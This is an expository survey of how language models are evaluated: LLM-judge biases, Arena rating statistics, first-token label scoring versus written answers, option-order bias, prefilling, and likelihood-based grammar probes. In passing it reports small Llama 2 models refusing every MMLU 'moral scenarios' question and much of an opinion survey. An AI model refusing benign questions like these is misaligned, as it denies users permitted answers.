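Two of the decision models come from Qwen3.8-27B, which also served as a writing judge. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse response, Qwen changed 6 more verdicts per 100 than changed by chance, while the two decision models changed 26 and 27 more. The decision models differ from Qwen both in their training and in how they give a verdict, so either difference could explain the gap.

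### What the corrections achieve

The simplest correction is to ask the judge twice, once with the responses in each order, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik also tried asking the judge to reason step by step, and combining both orders with reasoning and scores on five criteria. The table shows how often the judges agreed with human labels. MT-Bench contains ordinary chat responses, while in LLMBar the worse response is often superficially attractive.

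| Judge | MT-Bench, simple prompt | MT-Bench, combination | LLMBar, simple prompt | LLMBar, combination | LLMBar, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% | 83.5% |

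The combination clearly helped three judges on MT-Bench, but it lowered the accuracy of three judges on LLMBar. In every LLMBar pair, one response is better, so a tie always counts as an error. Asking in both orders, without the other changes, lowered agreement on LLMBar for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11 percentage points.

Reasoning reduced the judges' preference for markdown, for example from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4, but didn't eliminate it. Soumik recommends giving both responses the same formatting before judging them. Soumik found no correction that reduced length bias in every judge.

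### From human votes to a ranking

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks chat models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better response. The ranking uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as reward models, but gives each model, rather than each response, a score ξ. The probability that model A beats model B is σ(ξ_A − ξ_B), where σ is the logistic function.

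Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against model B. The scores that make these votes most probable satisfy ξ_A − ξ_B = log(60/40) = 0.405. Arena converts scores to the scale of chess ratings, where 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one. A's lead is therefore 0.405 × 400 / log 10, or about 70 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point to 140. With 600 wins in 1,000 votes, the lead is the same but the interval narrows to 48 to 92 points.

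With many models, a computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes at once, so two models can have a meaningful gap without ever having met. A set of ratings published with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the program that does this, gives OpenAI's o3 1,079 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,061. To predict how often o3 would win, the calculation runs in reverse:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−18.13/400)) = 0.526

With its 18-point lead, o3 would win about 53 of 100 votes, even though the intervals around the two ratings don't overlap. LMArena reports these intervals beside its scores and shows which models are tied.

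Human voters have biases too. In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. According to Arena, voters in these comparisons favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now adds terms for both effects to the formula. With only the position term added, the probability that the left-hand model A wins is σ(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ), where γ is the left-hand advantage estimated from the votes. This separates the advantage from the model scores ξ_A and ξ_B.

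Selective reporting can inflate ratings even when the statistics are sound. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that some developers tested models privately on Arena and published only selected scores. If a developer tests ten equally good variants and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows developers to test several unreleased variants anonymously. But a score from such a test is preliminary until the released model has enough new votes, and every listed model needs at least 1,000 votes in total.

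*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing a few votes can change which models rank highest. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) showed that people who want to promote a model can move it up the ranking. Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked agents by what happens during their work, such as whether users download the resulting files or ask for another attempt.

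### Noise, refusals and the choice of judge

If a model samples its answers, the same test can give a different score each time. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model answers question i correctly. If the tester draws n questions at random from a large pool and collects K answers to each, the variance of the average score is

[Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K] / n

The first term reflects the choice of test questions, and the second reflects randomness in the model's answers. If a model answers half of 400 questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points with one answer per question and 2.3 points with ten. Further answers help little because most of the remaining error comes from the choice of questions.

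Greedy decoding removes most of the sampling noise, but users may see answers that were sampled differently, and some commercial models don't let the tester set the temperature. Judges also add noise. On open-ended questions, the 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' tests repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts when they received the same request twice.

Testers also have to decide how to count refusals and other responses without a usable answer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20. It scores 60% if refusals count as errors and 75% if the tester leaves them out. Leaving them out also means that two models may be scored on different questions. If a request is harmful, a refusal may be the best response. Judges can refuse too. Lukassen and colleagues left out the rare cases in which a judge gave no verdict.

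Scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of 38 language models with human labels on four sets of paired responses. Accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 86%. On the part of LLMBar designed to mislead judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo was correct only 36% of the time, while the best version of GPT-4o was correct 85% of the time.

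More elaborate instructions didn't reliably help. As the judge, GPT-4o was right 85.7% of the time on average with a simple prompt, compared with 81.1% to 83.0% with the prompts from three popular benchmarks. On MT-Bench, however, all three benchmark prompts did better than the simple one.

Using several judges may not solve the problem, because they can share the same weaknesses. Lukassen and colleagues found that largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of decision models and of judges that write. The choice of judge model matters less when the judge has a reference answer to compare against. When Chandak and colleagues swapped one recent matcher for another, none of the changes in the ranking were statistically significant.

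## Does the likeliest answer token match the written answer?

With an open-weight model, a tester can score the option letters, let the model write an answer, and compare the two results for each question. They often differ because scoring the letters uses only a small part of the probability distribution that produces the written answer.

### One term of a sum

The probability that a response says A is a sum over every response that says A, whatever its wording. If t is the first token of the response, the sum is

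P(says A | x) = Σₜ p(t | x) × P(says A | x, t)

Label scoring uses only p("A" | x), the probability that the response opens with the letter. This is one term of the sum, and the other terms cover "The answer is A", "Sure! I'd go with A" and every response that reaches A after reasoning.

Suppose a chat model has these probabilities for a multiple-choice question:

| First token | Probability | Response then says A | Response then says C |
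|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" or "The" | 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "C" | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| "A" | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| Any other | 0.005 | unknown | unknown |

Label scoring returns C because 0.02 is larger than 0.005, and after the softmax C appears to have 80% of the probability. But the written answer is A with a probability of 0.97 × 0.8 + 0.005, or about 0.78, and C with a probability of about 0.12. The unknown responses could change either figure by at most 0.005.

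Assuming that a response that opens with a letter gives that letter as its answer, label scoring is certain to pick the most common written answer only if the top letter's lead over the next letter is larger than the total probability of all openings that aren't answer letters. Here the lead is 0.015 and those other openings total 0.975. Real chat models can concentrate probability just as heavily. Kim and No measured an average probability of 0.995 for the most likely opening token in mathematics answers from the chat version of Gemma 4 31B.

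The probability of the letter itself can also mislead, because a response that begins with the token "A" may continue "A possible answer could be C". Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) call this error first-token misinterpretation in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*.

Sampling can also cause disagreement. If A has probability 0.6 and C has 0.4, label scoring always returns A, but sampling returns C 40% of the time. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which compares ways of testing whether models use the right pronouns, derives a minimum rate of disagreement that depends on how strongly the most likely next token dominates. Greedy decoding removes this kind of disagreement but not the kind in the table.

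### How often the two answers differed

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) made the first detailed measurements in *My Answer is C*. They tested six chat models: Llama 2 in three sizes, two versions of Mistral 7B, and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. The questions came from MMLU and American opinion surveys, which offered "Refused" as an option. For the survey questions, they used four prompts. One asked the model to select an option, a stricter one asked for only a single letter, and the strictest asked it to start with a single letter. The fourth showed the format with a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C".

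The models answered using greedy decoding, and each question appeared ten times with the options in different orders. To identify the option chosen in each written answer, the researchers labelled 2,070 survey responses by hand and used them to train and test a classifier. The classifier was right 99% of the time, while a search for a letter followed by a full stop was right 55% of the time.

On the survey questions, the written answer differed from the top-scoring letter 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, with the prompt that asked for a single letter, the results were:

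| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

First-token scoring understated every model's accuracy, especially for the two models whose first-token and written answers differed most. Mixtral's first-token and written answers differed on 9% of questions, but its two scores were only 0.4 points apart because it got nearly as many questions right only by first token as it did only in writing.

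Refusals caused part of the disagreement. Some responses chose the "Refused" option, and others declined to answer at all. The smallest Llama 2 model refused 51.4% of the survey questions, while the largest refused fewer than 10%. The small model also refused every question in the MMLU subject "moral scenarios", which asks whether briefly described behaviour is clearly wrong. Label scoring still recorded an answer to each of these questions, although a user would have received a refusal. Even without the refusals, considerable disagreement remained.

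In five of the six models, the prompt with the dummy question produced more disagreement than the instruction to start with a letter. With the dummy question, first-token scoring of Llama 2 70B chose C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the strict instruction, while the written answers were spread more evenly. The model's first-token probabilities seem to have followed the "C" in the example. When the researchers replaced it with "A/B/C", both kinds of answer shifted towards A and B.

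### Chat models can agree with their text more than base models do

*Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024), another study from the same month, tested ten base and chat models on MMLU, on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on Belebele, a reading test. The models included base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and of the three sizes of Llama 2. In 11 of the 12 comparisons between these versions, label scores matched written answers more often in the chat version than in the base model. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, agreement rose from 69.3% in the base model to 81.4% in the chat version. The exception was Mistral on MMLU, where agreement fell from 43.5% to 39.2%.

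This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who tested no base models. A base model's text is an unreliable standard because it may go off topic or never give an option. Chat training can raise agreement by making the text clearer, even if it also moves probability away from the option letters.

The prompts matter too. The label-scoring prompt of Lyu and colleagues ended with "The correct answer is", so a letter was a natural next token. Wang and colleagues read the probabilities at the start of the response, where "Sure" was natural. Both teams tested the same Llama 2 chat models on MMLU:

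| Model | Differ at start of response (Wang) | Differ after "The correct answer is" (Lyu) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 15.5% |

The studies also differed in other ways, such as how they collected the written answers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. But the pattern fits the explanation, since the smallest model has by far the widest gap between the two columns, while the largest, which was better at following the requested format, has almost none.

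Scoring the full text of each option agreed with the written answers less often than scoring the letters did. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, agreement was 53.9% for full text and 81.4% for letters. Some researchers still score full answers to avoid the first-token problem. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can tell how many bits their own weights use, cites the mismatch and compares the log-likelihoods of complete answers such as "16-bit". These answers all have the same number of tokens, so none has the advantage of being shorter. But each is scored as the opening of the response, so its likelihood is still only one term of the sum.

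### When the options change places

Moving the correct option from B to D often changes whether a model chooses it, although the move should make no difference if the model has learned the answer. The change occurs because the model favours either certain letters or certain places in the list. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, reordering could change scores by about 13% to 85%.

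Most of the early evidence came from first-token scoring, so *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether written answers were steadier. The team shuffled the options of MMLU questions several times and measured the entropy of the resulting answers. An entropy of 0 means the model always chose the same option, and an even split between two options gives an entropy of 1.

| Model | Answers that differ | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written |
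|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

In the three models whose first-token and written answers often disagreed, the written answers were steadier than the first-token answers, including when questions contained typing errors or swapped words. When the researchers added three options, such as "I don't know", the first-token answer changed on up to nearly 70% of questions, far more often than the written answer.

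Some of the first-token problem came from reading the wrong position. Llama 2 always began with a space token, and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". Reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma made the letter scores slightly steadier, but still less steady than the written answers. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions on moral scenarios, which makes its written answers look perfectly unbiased there. But refusals can't explain the whole difference, because Gemma rarely gave an answer outside the options.

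Written answers can be less steady than likelihood scores. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, told Llama 3.1 8B to answer MMLU questions as various people, such as a woman or a refugee, and to reply with only a letter. Its accuracy varied less across these roles when the researchers scored likelihoods (an average standard deviation of 0.013) than when the model wrote the letter (0.020). They measured changes in accuracy, not in individual answers, and they sampled the text at a low temperature, which may have added some noise. Still, if a model reliably replies with only a letter, its written answers have no obvious advantage in steadiness.

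### Two parts of option-order bias

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, studied order effects in the first-token scores of 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once beside each letter. If the model sticks with one option, its answers fall equally on all the letters. Any unevenness in the total must therefore come from questions where the model changes its answer, which gives an exact identity:

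spread of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew

The spread is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen option changes, and the skew is the same standard deviation for those questions alone. A model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 has the same spread, 0.02, as one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.20. The first model has more unstable answers, but they lean less towards particular letters.

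More accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95. This is partly arithmetic, because each question that flips produces at least one wrong answer, so a model that is right 95% of the time on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. But the correlation also held where this limit had no effect. Flips were concentrated on questions where the top two options had similar probabilities.

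The researchers then compared two corrections. PriDe estimates how much the model favours each letter regardless of content, and divides that preference out. The other method asks the question with the options in their original order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities. The table shows how much accuracy changed when all the correct answers were placed at one letter or another, and how many pairs of models swapped rank when the options were rotated.

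| Correction | Range of accuracy | Pairs that changed places | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points |
| Original and reversed order | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points |
| PriDe, then both orders | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points |

PriDe mainly reduced the skew, while using both orders mainly reduced the flips. Using both orders also increased the share of questions with a consistently wrong answer by 6.2 points, more than it raised accuracy.

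PriDe also can't recover an answer that the model would have written after opening with "Sure". In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the written answers of Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B were more accurate and less affected by option order than their PriDe-corrected first-token answers.

Order effects are smaller in recent models but persist. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which has models choose among candidate answers about videos, found no significant preference for A in GPT-5.6 Sol, though some position bias remained. In the military escalation scenarios of *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose the first of five randomly ordered options 22.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected without position bias. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference across 29,580 answers, but a bias this small would hardly affect most conclusions.

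A small average effect can hide larger changes in individual answers. *Off-Target Effects* tested a Korean model on questions about social bias that offered an "unknown" option. Using a single order of the options misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by 0.21 percentage points, but the model switched between "unknown" and a definite answer on 7.8% of the questions when the options were reordered.

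### Stricter instructions

A simple remedy is to tell the model to answer with a letter. In Wang and colleagues' survey tests, stricter instructions reduced disagreement in every model except Mistral 7B v0.2, but never eliminated it. For *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read the responses of eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. First-token answers matched the human reading 74.7% of the time without a format instruction, 94.1% with one, and 90.4% with worked examples.

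Instructions can also hurt accuracy. When Cappelletti and colleagues added "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the prompts for eight chat models, six of the models lost accuracy on ARC-Easy. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 90.2% to 78.7%. On MMLU, though, the same instruction raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 33.9% to 70.2%.

### Supplying the first words

A prefill such as "My answer is" moves the measurement past the polite opening. Cappelletti and colleagues began each response with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then scored the letters as usual. They also checked how often a letter was the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. On MMLU:

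| Model | Letter ranks first, no prefill | Letter ranks first, prefill | Label accuracy, no prefill | Label accuracy, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

The prefill worked almost perfectly on Llama but only partly on Phi-4. Yet Phi-4's label accuracy was already 76.4% when a letter ranked first on only about a tenth of the questions. The order of the letters can contain information about the answer even when all of them are unlikely, so a label score can still be useful when the model doesn't open with a letter. But the tester then needs other evidence to trust the score.

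Prefilling raised average label accuracy across 14 benchmarks by 1.8 points (Ministral 8B) to 25.9 points (Gemma 2 9B). On three benchmarks that the researchers examined more closely, prefilled label scoring was often at least as accurate as free written answers, which other models had sorted into the answer options. But the researchers compared overall accuracy, not the answers to individual questions.

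Prefills can fail completely. Ansari found that when Mistral-7B-Instruct was asked for a random number and its reply was prefilled with "Answer: ", it gave all the valid replies a probability of less than 0.0001. A missing space or line break may be the cause. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scoring the Wrong Question* that the chat templates for Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B omit the final space or line break, so the next token may be a space instead of an answer. They cite *Mind the Gap* (2025), which found that accuracy changed by up to 11% depending on how spaces were handled.

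Adding a space before each answer option, the obvious fix for low option mass, can make scoring worse. Guo and colleagues tried this with a prompt that asks for a rating from 1 to 5. In one Qwen3 model, it raised the option mass from about 0.00001 to 0.994, but all five ratings then began with the same space token, so first-token scoring gave them identical scores. It is safer to put the space in the prompt and confirm that each option starts with a different token.

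### Restricting the output

A tester can also use restricted decoding, which blocks every token except the permitted letters so that the model always writes a valid answer. If the block applies to the first token and the decoding is greedy, the result is the same as label scoring. In the example with "Sure" and "The", the model would write C, although without the block it would answer A about 78% of the time.

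Restricted decoding therefore makes the text match the label score by changing the text. It also removes a useful warning sign, because the tester can no longer see when the model would have written something else. The restriction is less risky if it is applied later in the response, when the model is about to name an option anyway.

### Letting the model reason first

All these remedies have the model answer immediately, but many models do better if they reason first. Molfese and colleagues describe a trade-off in which strict formats make answers easier to extract but can hinder the model's reasoning.

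If z is a piece of reasoning, the probability of the answer A is

P(says A | x) = Σ p(z | x) × P(says A | x, z), over all z

If a tester lets the model write its reasoning and then reads the letter probabilities, those probabilities depend on that particular line of reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so it must be A", the probability of A may be close to 1, even if the model would have reached C on another attempt. To estimate the overall probability of A, the tester has to sample several lines of reasoning. If seven out of ten lead to A, the estimate is about 0.7, but the model has then written ten responses and label scoring no longer saves any compute.

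Reading the letter from the text is usually simpler. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, looks for a letter between two answer tags. At first its developers gave no credit to a response without a properly formed tag. After examining the models' responses, they added fallback rules that accept a letter with extra text inside the tag, a bare letter, or a phrase such as "the answer is B". A response that fits none of the rules scores zero, but the tester can inspect it and fix the rules.

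### What has changed with newer models

Several newer models readily reply with a letter to an ordinary multiple-choice question. Guo and colleagues had Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters use short notes to answer questions about 240 passages. The most likely letter matched the greedy written answer whenever a program could find an answer in the model's reply. In *MORABLES* (2025), a test about the morals of fables, Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% by its first generated token and 71.0% by its letter probabilities on a sample of 100 questions. This comparison covers only the effect of sampling the letter, because it ignores any later text.

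The mismatch returns when the prompt is more complicated. Guo and colleagues showed models a short note and a reading question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked the models how many out of 100 people who had read only the note would answer correctly, and offered the choices 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The scoring program compared the probabilities the model assigned to those five numbers.

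With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-4B started to answer the reading question instead of giving the requested forecast. For 118 of 120 prompts, its most likely next token was a letter. The five numbers together typically had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, yet the program still calculated a forecast from their probabilities. In one case, the model's full response was "A" followed by "50" on the next line, so it gave the forecast, but only after the position where the program had read the probabilities.

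The researchers checked whether the forecasts were higher when a reader (the same model, given only the note) was correct. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average AUC across the three Qwen3 models was 0.493, and prefilling "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised it to 0.615. The prefill also raised the typical option mass above one half in all nine models tested with this prompt.

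The prefill had fixed where the program read the answer, but the improved forecasts were still poor. Their average squared error was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 that a constant forecast of 50% would get.

Low option mass doesn't always make a score useless. Guo and colleagues also tested a program that asks a model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability of the word "True". On trivia questions, that probability didn't separate the Qwen3 models' right answers from their wrong ones (AUC 0.473). "True" and "False" together typically had less than one ten-millionth of the probability. Yet comparing the two words with each other gave an AUC of 0.860, although the same kind of rescaling had failed for the forecasts. Low option mass can be a sign that the model is about to write something else, but testers have to compare the scores with the right answers to find out whether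 they still work.

Testers can't make these comparisons for many commercial models. *MORABLES* obtained GPT-4o's probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, which consistently included the answer letters, but could get none from Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini or DeepSeek R1. Some benchmarks therefore use different methods for different models. In their test of graduate mathematics, Raimondi and colleagues ranked the log-likelihoods of full answers for open-weight models and had closed models write their answers. A gap between an open and a closed model on such a test may partly reflect the difference in method.

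## When does likelihood show more than asking does?

Label scores and written answers both depend on a question, and a model can fail to handle the question even if it has learned the answer. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of possible next words without asking a question. For example, to test whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects, the tester can supply the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. A model that gives "are" the higher probability has learned something about agreement, whether or not it can answer questions about grammar.

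In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared this direct method with questions such as "What word is most likely to come next?" A correct answer requires both the knowledge and the ability to report it. If a model's answers matched its predictions perfectly, "are" would have the same probability after the question as after the words alone.

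### Four tasks, with and without a question

Hu and Levy ran four experiments, listed here roughly in order of distance from ordinary next-word prediction.

| Task | Direct comparison | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a word | Probability of "wings" after a sentence about butterflies that lacks its last word | Which word comes next? |
| Compare two words | "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" | Which of these two words is likelier? |
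| Judge one sentence | "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" | Is this a good English sentence, yes or no? |
| Compare two sentences | The same | Which sentence is better, 1 or 2? |

The researchers worded each question in three ways, from a short question to a longer one that put more text between the sentence and the answer. They measured the probabilities of possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No", rather than having the model write one. They tested three sizes of Flan-T5, which is instruction-tuned, and three OpenAI models: a version of GPT-3, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also had reinforcement learning.

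The direct method was nearly always the most accurate. Questions about grammar worked better when they showed both sentences than when they showed one, at least for models that did better than chance. The direct scores also correlated less with the answers to questions as the task became less like predicting a word and as the wording became less like the bare text. A wrong answer to a question about grammar is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the grammar.

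Part of the gap may come from the mismatch between first token and text, because two of the three wordings of the grammar questions did not end with "Answer:", which would have made "Yes" or "1" a natural next token. Hu and Levy also gave the models no worked examples. But asking worked better in a small Mandarin test, where one of the OpenAI models was right on about 80% of sentence comparisons when asked and 60% by direct probability. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may score a Chinese sentence badly on its own, and that the Chinese text of the question helped.

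### What a minimal pair controls

"Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" form a minimal pair because they differ only in the form of the verb. Long sentences and rare words lower a log-likelihood whether or not the grammar is right. These two sentences have the same length, and the log-probabilities of "Every child" cancel when the tester subtracts one total from the other, so any difference comes from the verb and the words after it.

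"Has" and "have" may still differ in frequency, which can affect the scores. Some pairs avoid this problem by using the same words in a different order, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny" in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024). Another solution is to change only the context. In *Log probability scores provide a closer match to human plausibility judgments*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues scored the sentence "Aalok and Ben are friends" once after "Aalok likes Ben" and once after "Aalok hates Ben". The scored sentence is identical, so its length and frequency can't favour either context.

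Minimal pairs had a mostly informal justification until Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, derived one from a simple account of how people write. A writer has a message m and usually expresses it grammatically, as the sentence s, but occasionally makes an error and writes s′ instead. If errors are rare and s′ is one error away from s, then approximately

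log P(s) = log P(m)

log P(s′) = log P(m) + log ε + log A

Here ε is the probability of an error, and A is a factor that they treat as the same for every pair. It depends on how many different errors the writer could have made and how common similar messages are. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the message:

log P(s) − log P(s′) = −log ε − log A

When two sentences convey the same message, the difference between their likelihood scores reflects how rare the error in one of them is, however unusual the message. If they suggest different messages, the difference no longer isolates the error. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

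Across 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, as the formulas predict. The correlation was generally weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. But the derivation describes text that people write, and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested only base models. A chat model is no longer optimized to predict such text, so experiments are needed to show whether the method still works for it.

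### Plausible events in base and chat models

Kauf and colleagues ran such an experiment on knowledge of everyday events. They tested the base and chat versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT, on pairs of sentences in which one is more plausible than the other. The table shows how often the more plausible sentence had the higher log-likelihood, first for the base model and then for its chat version. The last column shows how often people's average rating was higher for that sentence.

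| Example of the less plausible sentence | Mistral | Falcon | MPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy tutored the nanny | 82%, 73% | 79%, 74% | 71%, 71% | 95% |
| The laptop bought the teacher | 95%, 93% | 97%, 94% | 93%, 93% | 100% |
| The actor won the battle | 91%, 93% | 92%, 91% | 93%, 93% | 99% |

Log-likelihood worked well in all six models, but when asked, both versions of Falcon and MPT performed at chance with every prompt. A tester who had only asked would have concluded that these models could not distinguish plausible events from implausible ones.

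Mistral shows the opposite pattern after tuning. On pairs like the one about the nanny, its log-likelihood score fell from 82% to 73%, while its score on the best prompt, which asked it to choose between the two sentences, rose from 63% to 84%. Likelihood scored 19 points higher than asking before tuning and 11 points lower afterward. The tuned model is unlikely to have lost the knowledge, since it answered better than before, so a drop in a likelihood score after chat training doesn't prove that a model has forgotten anything.

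Across the chat models, much of the decline on these pairs came from active sentences. Performance fell less on the passive versions, such as "The boy was tutored by the nanny". Tuning seems to have made the log-likelihoods depend more on the form of the sentence. The results of asking also depended on how the question was put. When Kauf and colleagues had the tuned Mistral choose between the two sentences, it scored 84%, but when they had it rate each sentence from 1 to 7, it scored 61%.

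Ivanova and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models. For MPT with 30 billion parameters, the log-likelihood score was 82% in the base version and 83% in the chat version. When they asked which of two contexts made more sense, the base version scored 49% and the chat version 51%. The chat version picked the first context in 336 of 350 questions. Its log-likelihoods distinguished friends from enemies, but its choices between "1" and "2" did not reflect that distinction.

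The result also depends on which words the tester measures the likelihood of. In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues used the sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail". It makes sense if the girl has dressed up as a canary, but not if the previous sentence only says that she is cute. Depending on the model, the probability of "beak" was higher in the sensible context in 90% to 99% of cases, but the probability of the whole sentence was higher in only 76% to 84%. Once "beak" has appeared, the yellow tail is not very surprising in either context, and the rest of the sentence can reduce the difference or even reverse it.

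### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which is how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. For example, a tired person may lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten English. Hu and Levy suggest that, if the distinction applies to language models at all, the probabilities a model assigns to strings correspond to competence and its responses to prompts correspond to performance.

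The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. A person can recover from an error with more time, but a model's next-token distribution is fixed once its weights and context are fixed, so Katzir concludes that its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy reply that a model's errors can be corrected by giving it worked examples or letting it reason before it answers. A failure on one prompt therefore needn't mean that the model lacks the knowledge, though string probabilities may still miss some of what it has learned, since they too are an output of the network.

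The idea of task demands avoids the word "competence". A question about grammar requires a model to know what "grammatical" means, apply that to a quoted sentence, and turn the result into "Yes" or "1". Hu, Wilcox and colleagues imagine a model trained on text that never contains the word "grammatical". It could learn the same grammar as other models and still fail the question. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares this with research on children, who can sometimes pick the right answer from a set before they can produce it. Picking is also easier for a model, because it requires a less precise probability distribution than producing the answer.

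The demands of answering questions make it harder for a linguist to find out what a network can learn from text. But a chat model that can't answer questions doesn't help its users much, even if it ranks sentences well.

### The dispute over grammaticality judgments

The choice of method decided the result in a dispute about whether language models know grammar as people do. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models ten times whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered yes 74.7% of the time, although half the sentences were ungrammatical. They also changed their answers when asked about the same sentence again. People who judged the same sentences did much better.

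In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) wrote a matching counterpart for each sentence and compared the probabilities that two of the models gave to each pair. The grammatical sentence nearly always had the higher probability, except in pairs with clauses nested inside other clauses, on which people scored only 47.1%. The size of the difference in probability also predicted how many people would accept a sentence, with correlations of about 0.7.

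In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected to holding people and models to different standards. The people in the experiment had judged one sentence at a time, without seeing a counterpart. If probability measured grammaticality, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But even the best cut-off classified only about 60% of the sentences correctly, little better than the models had done when asked.

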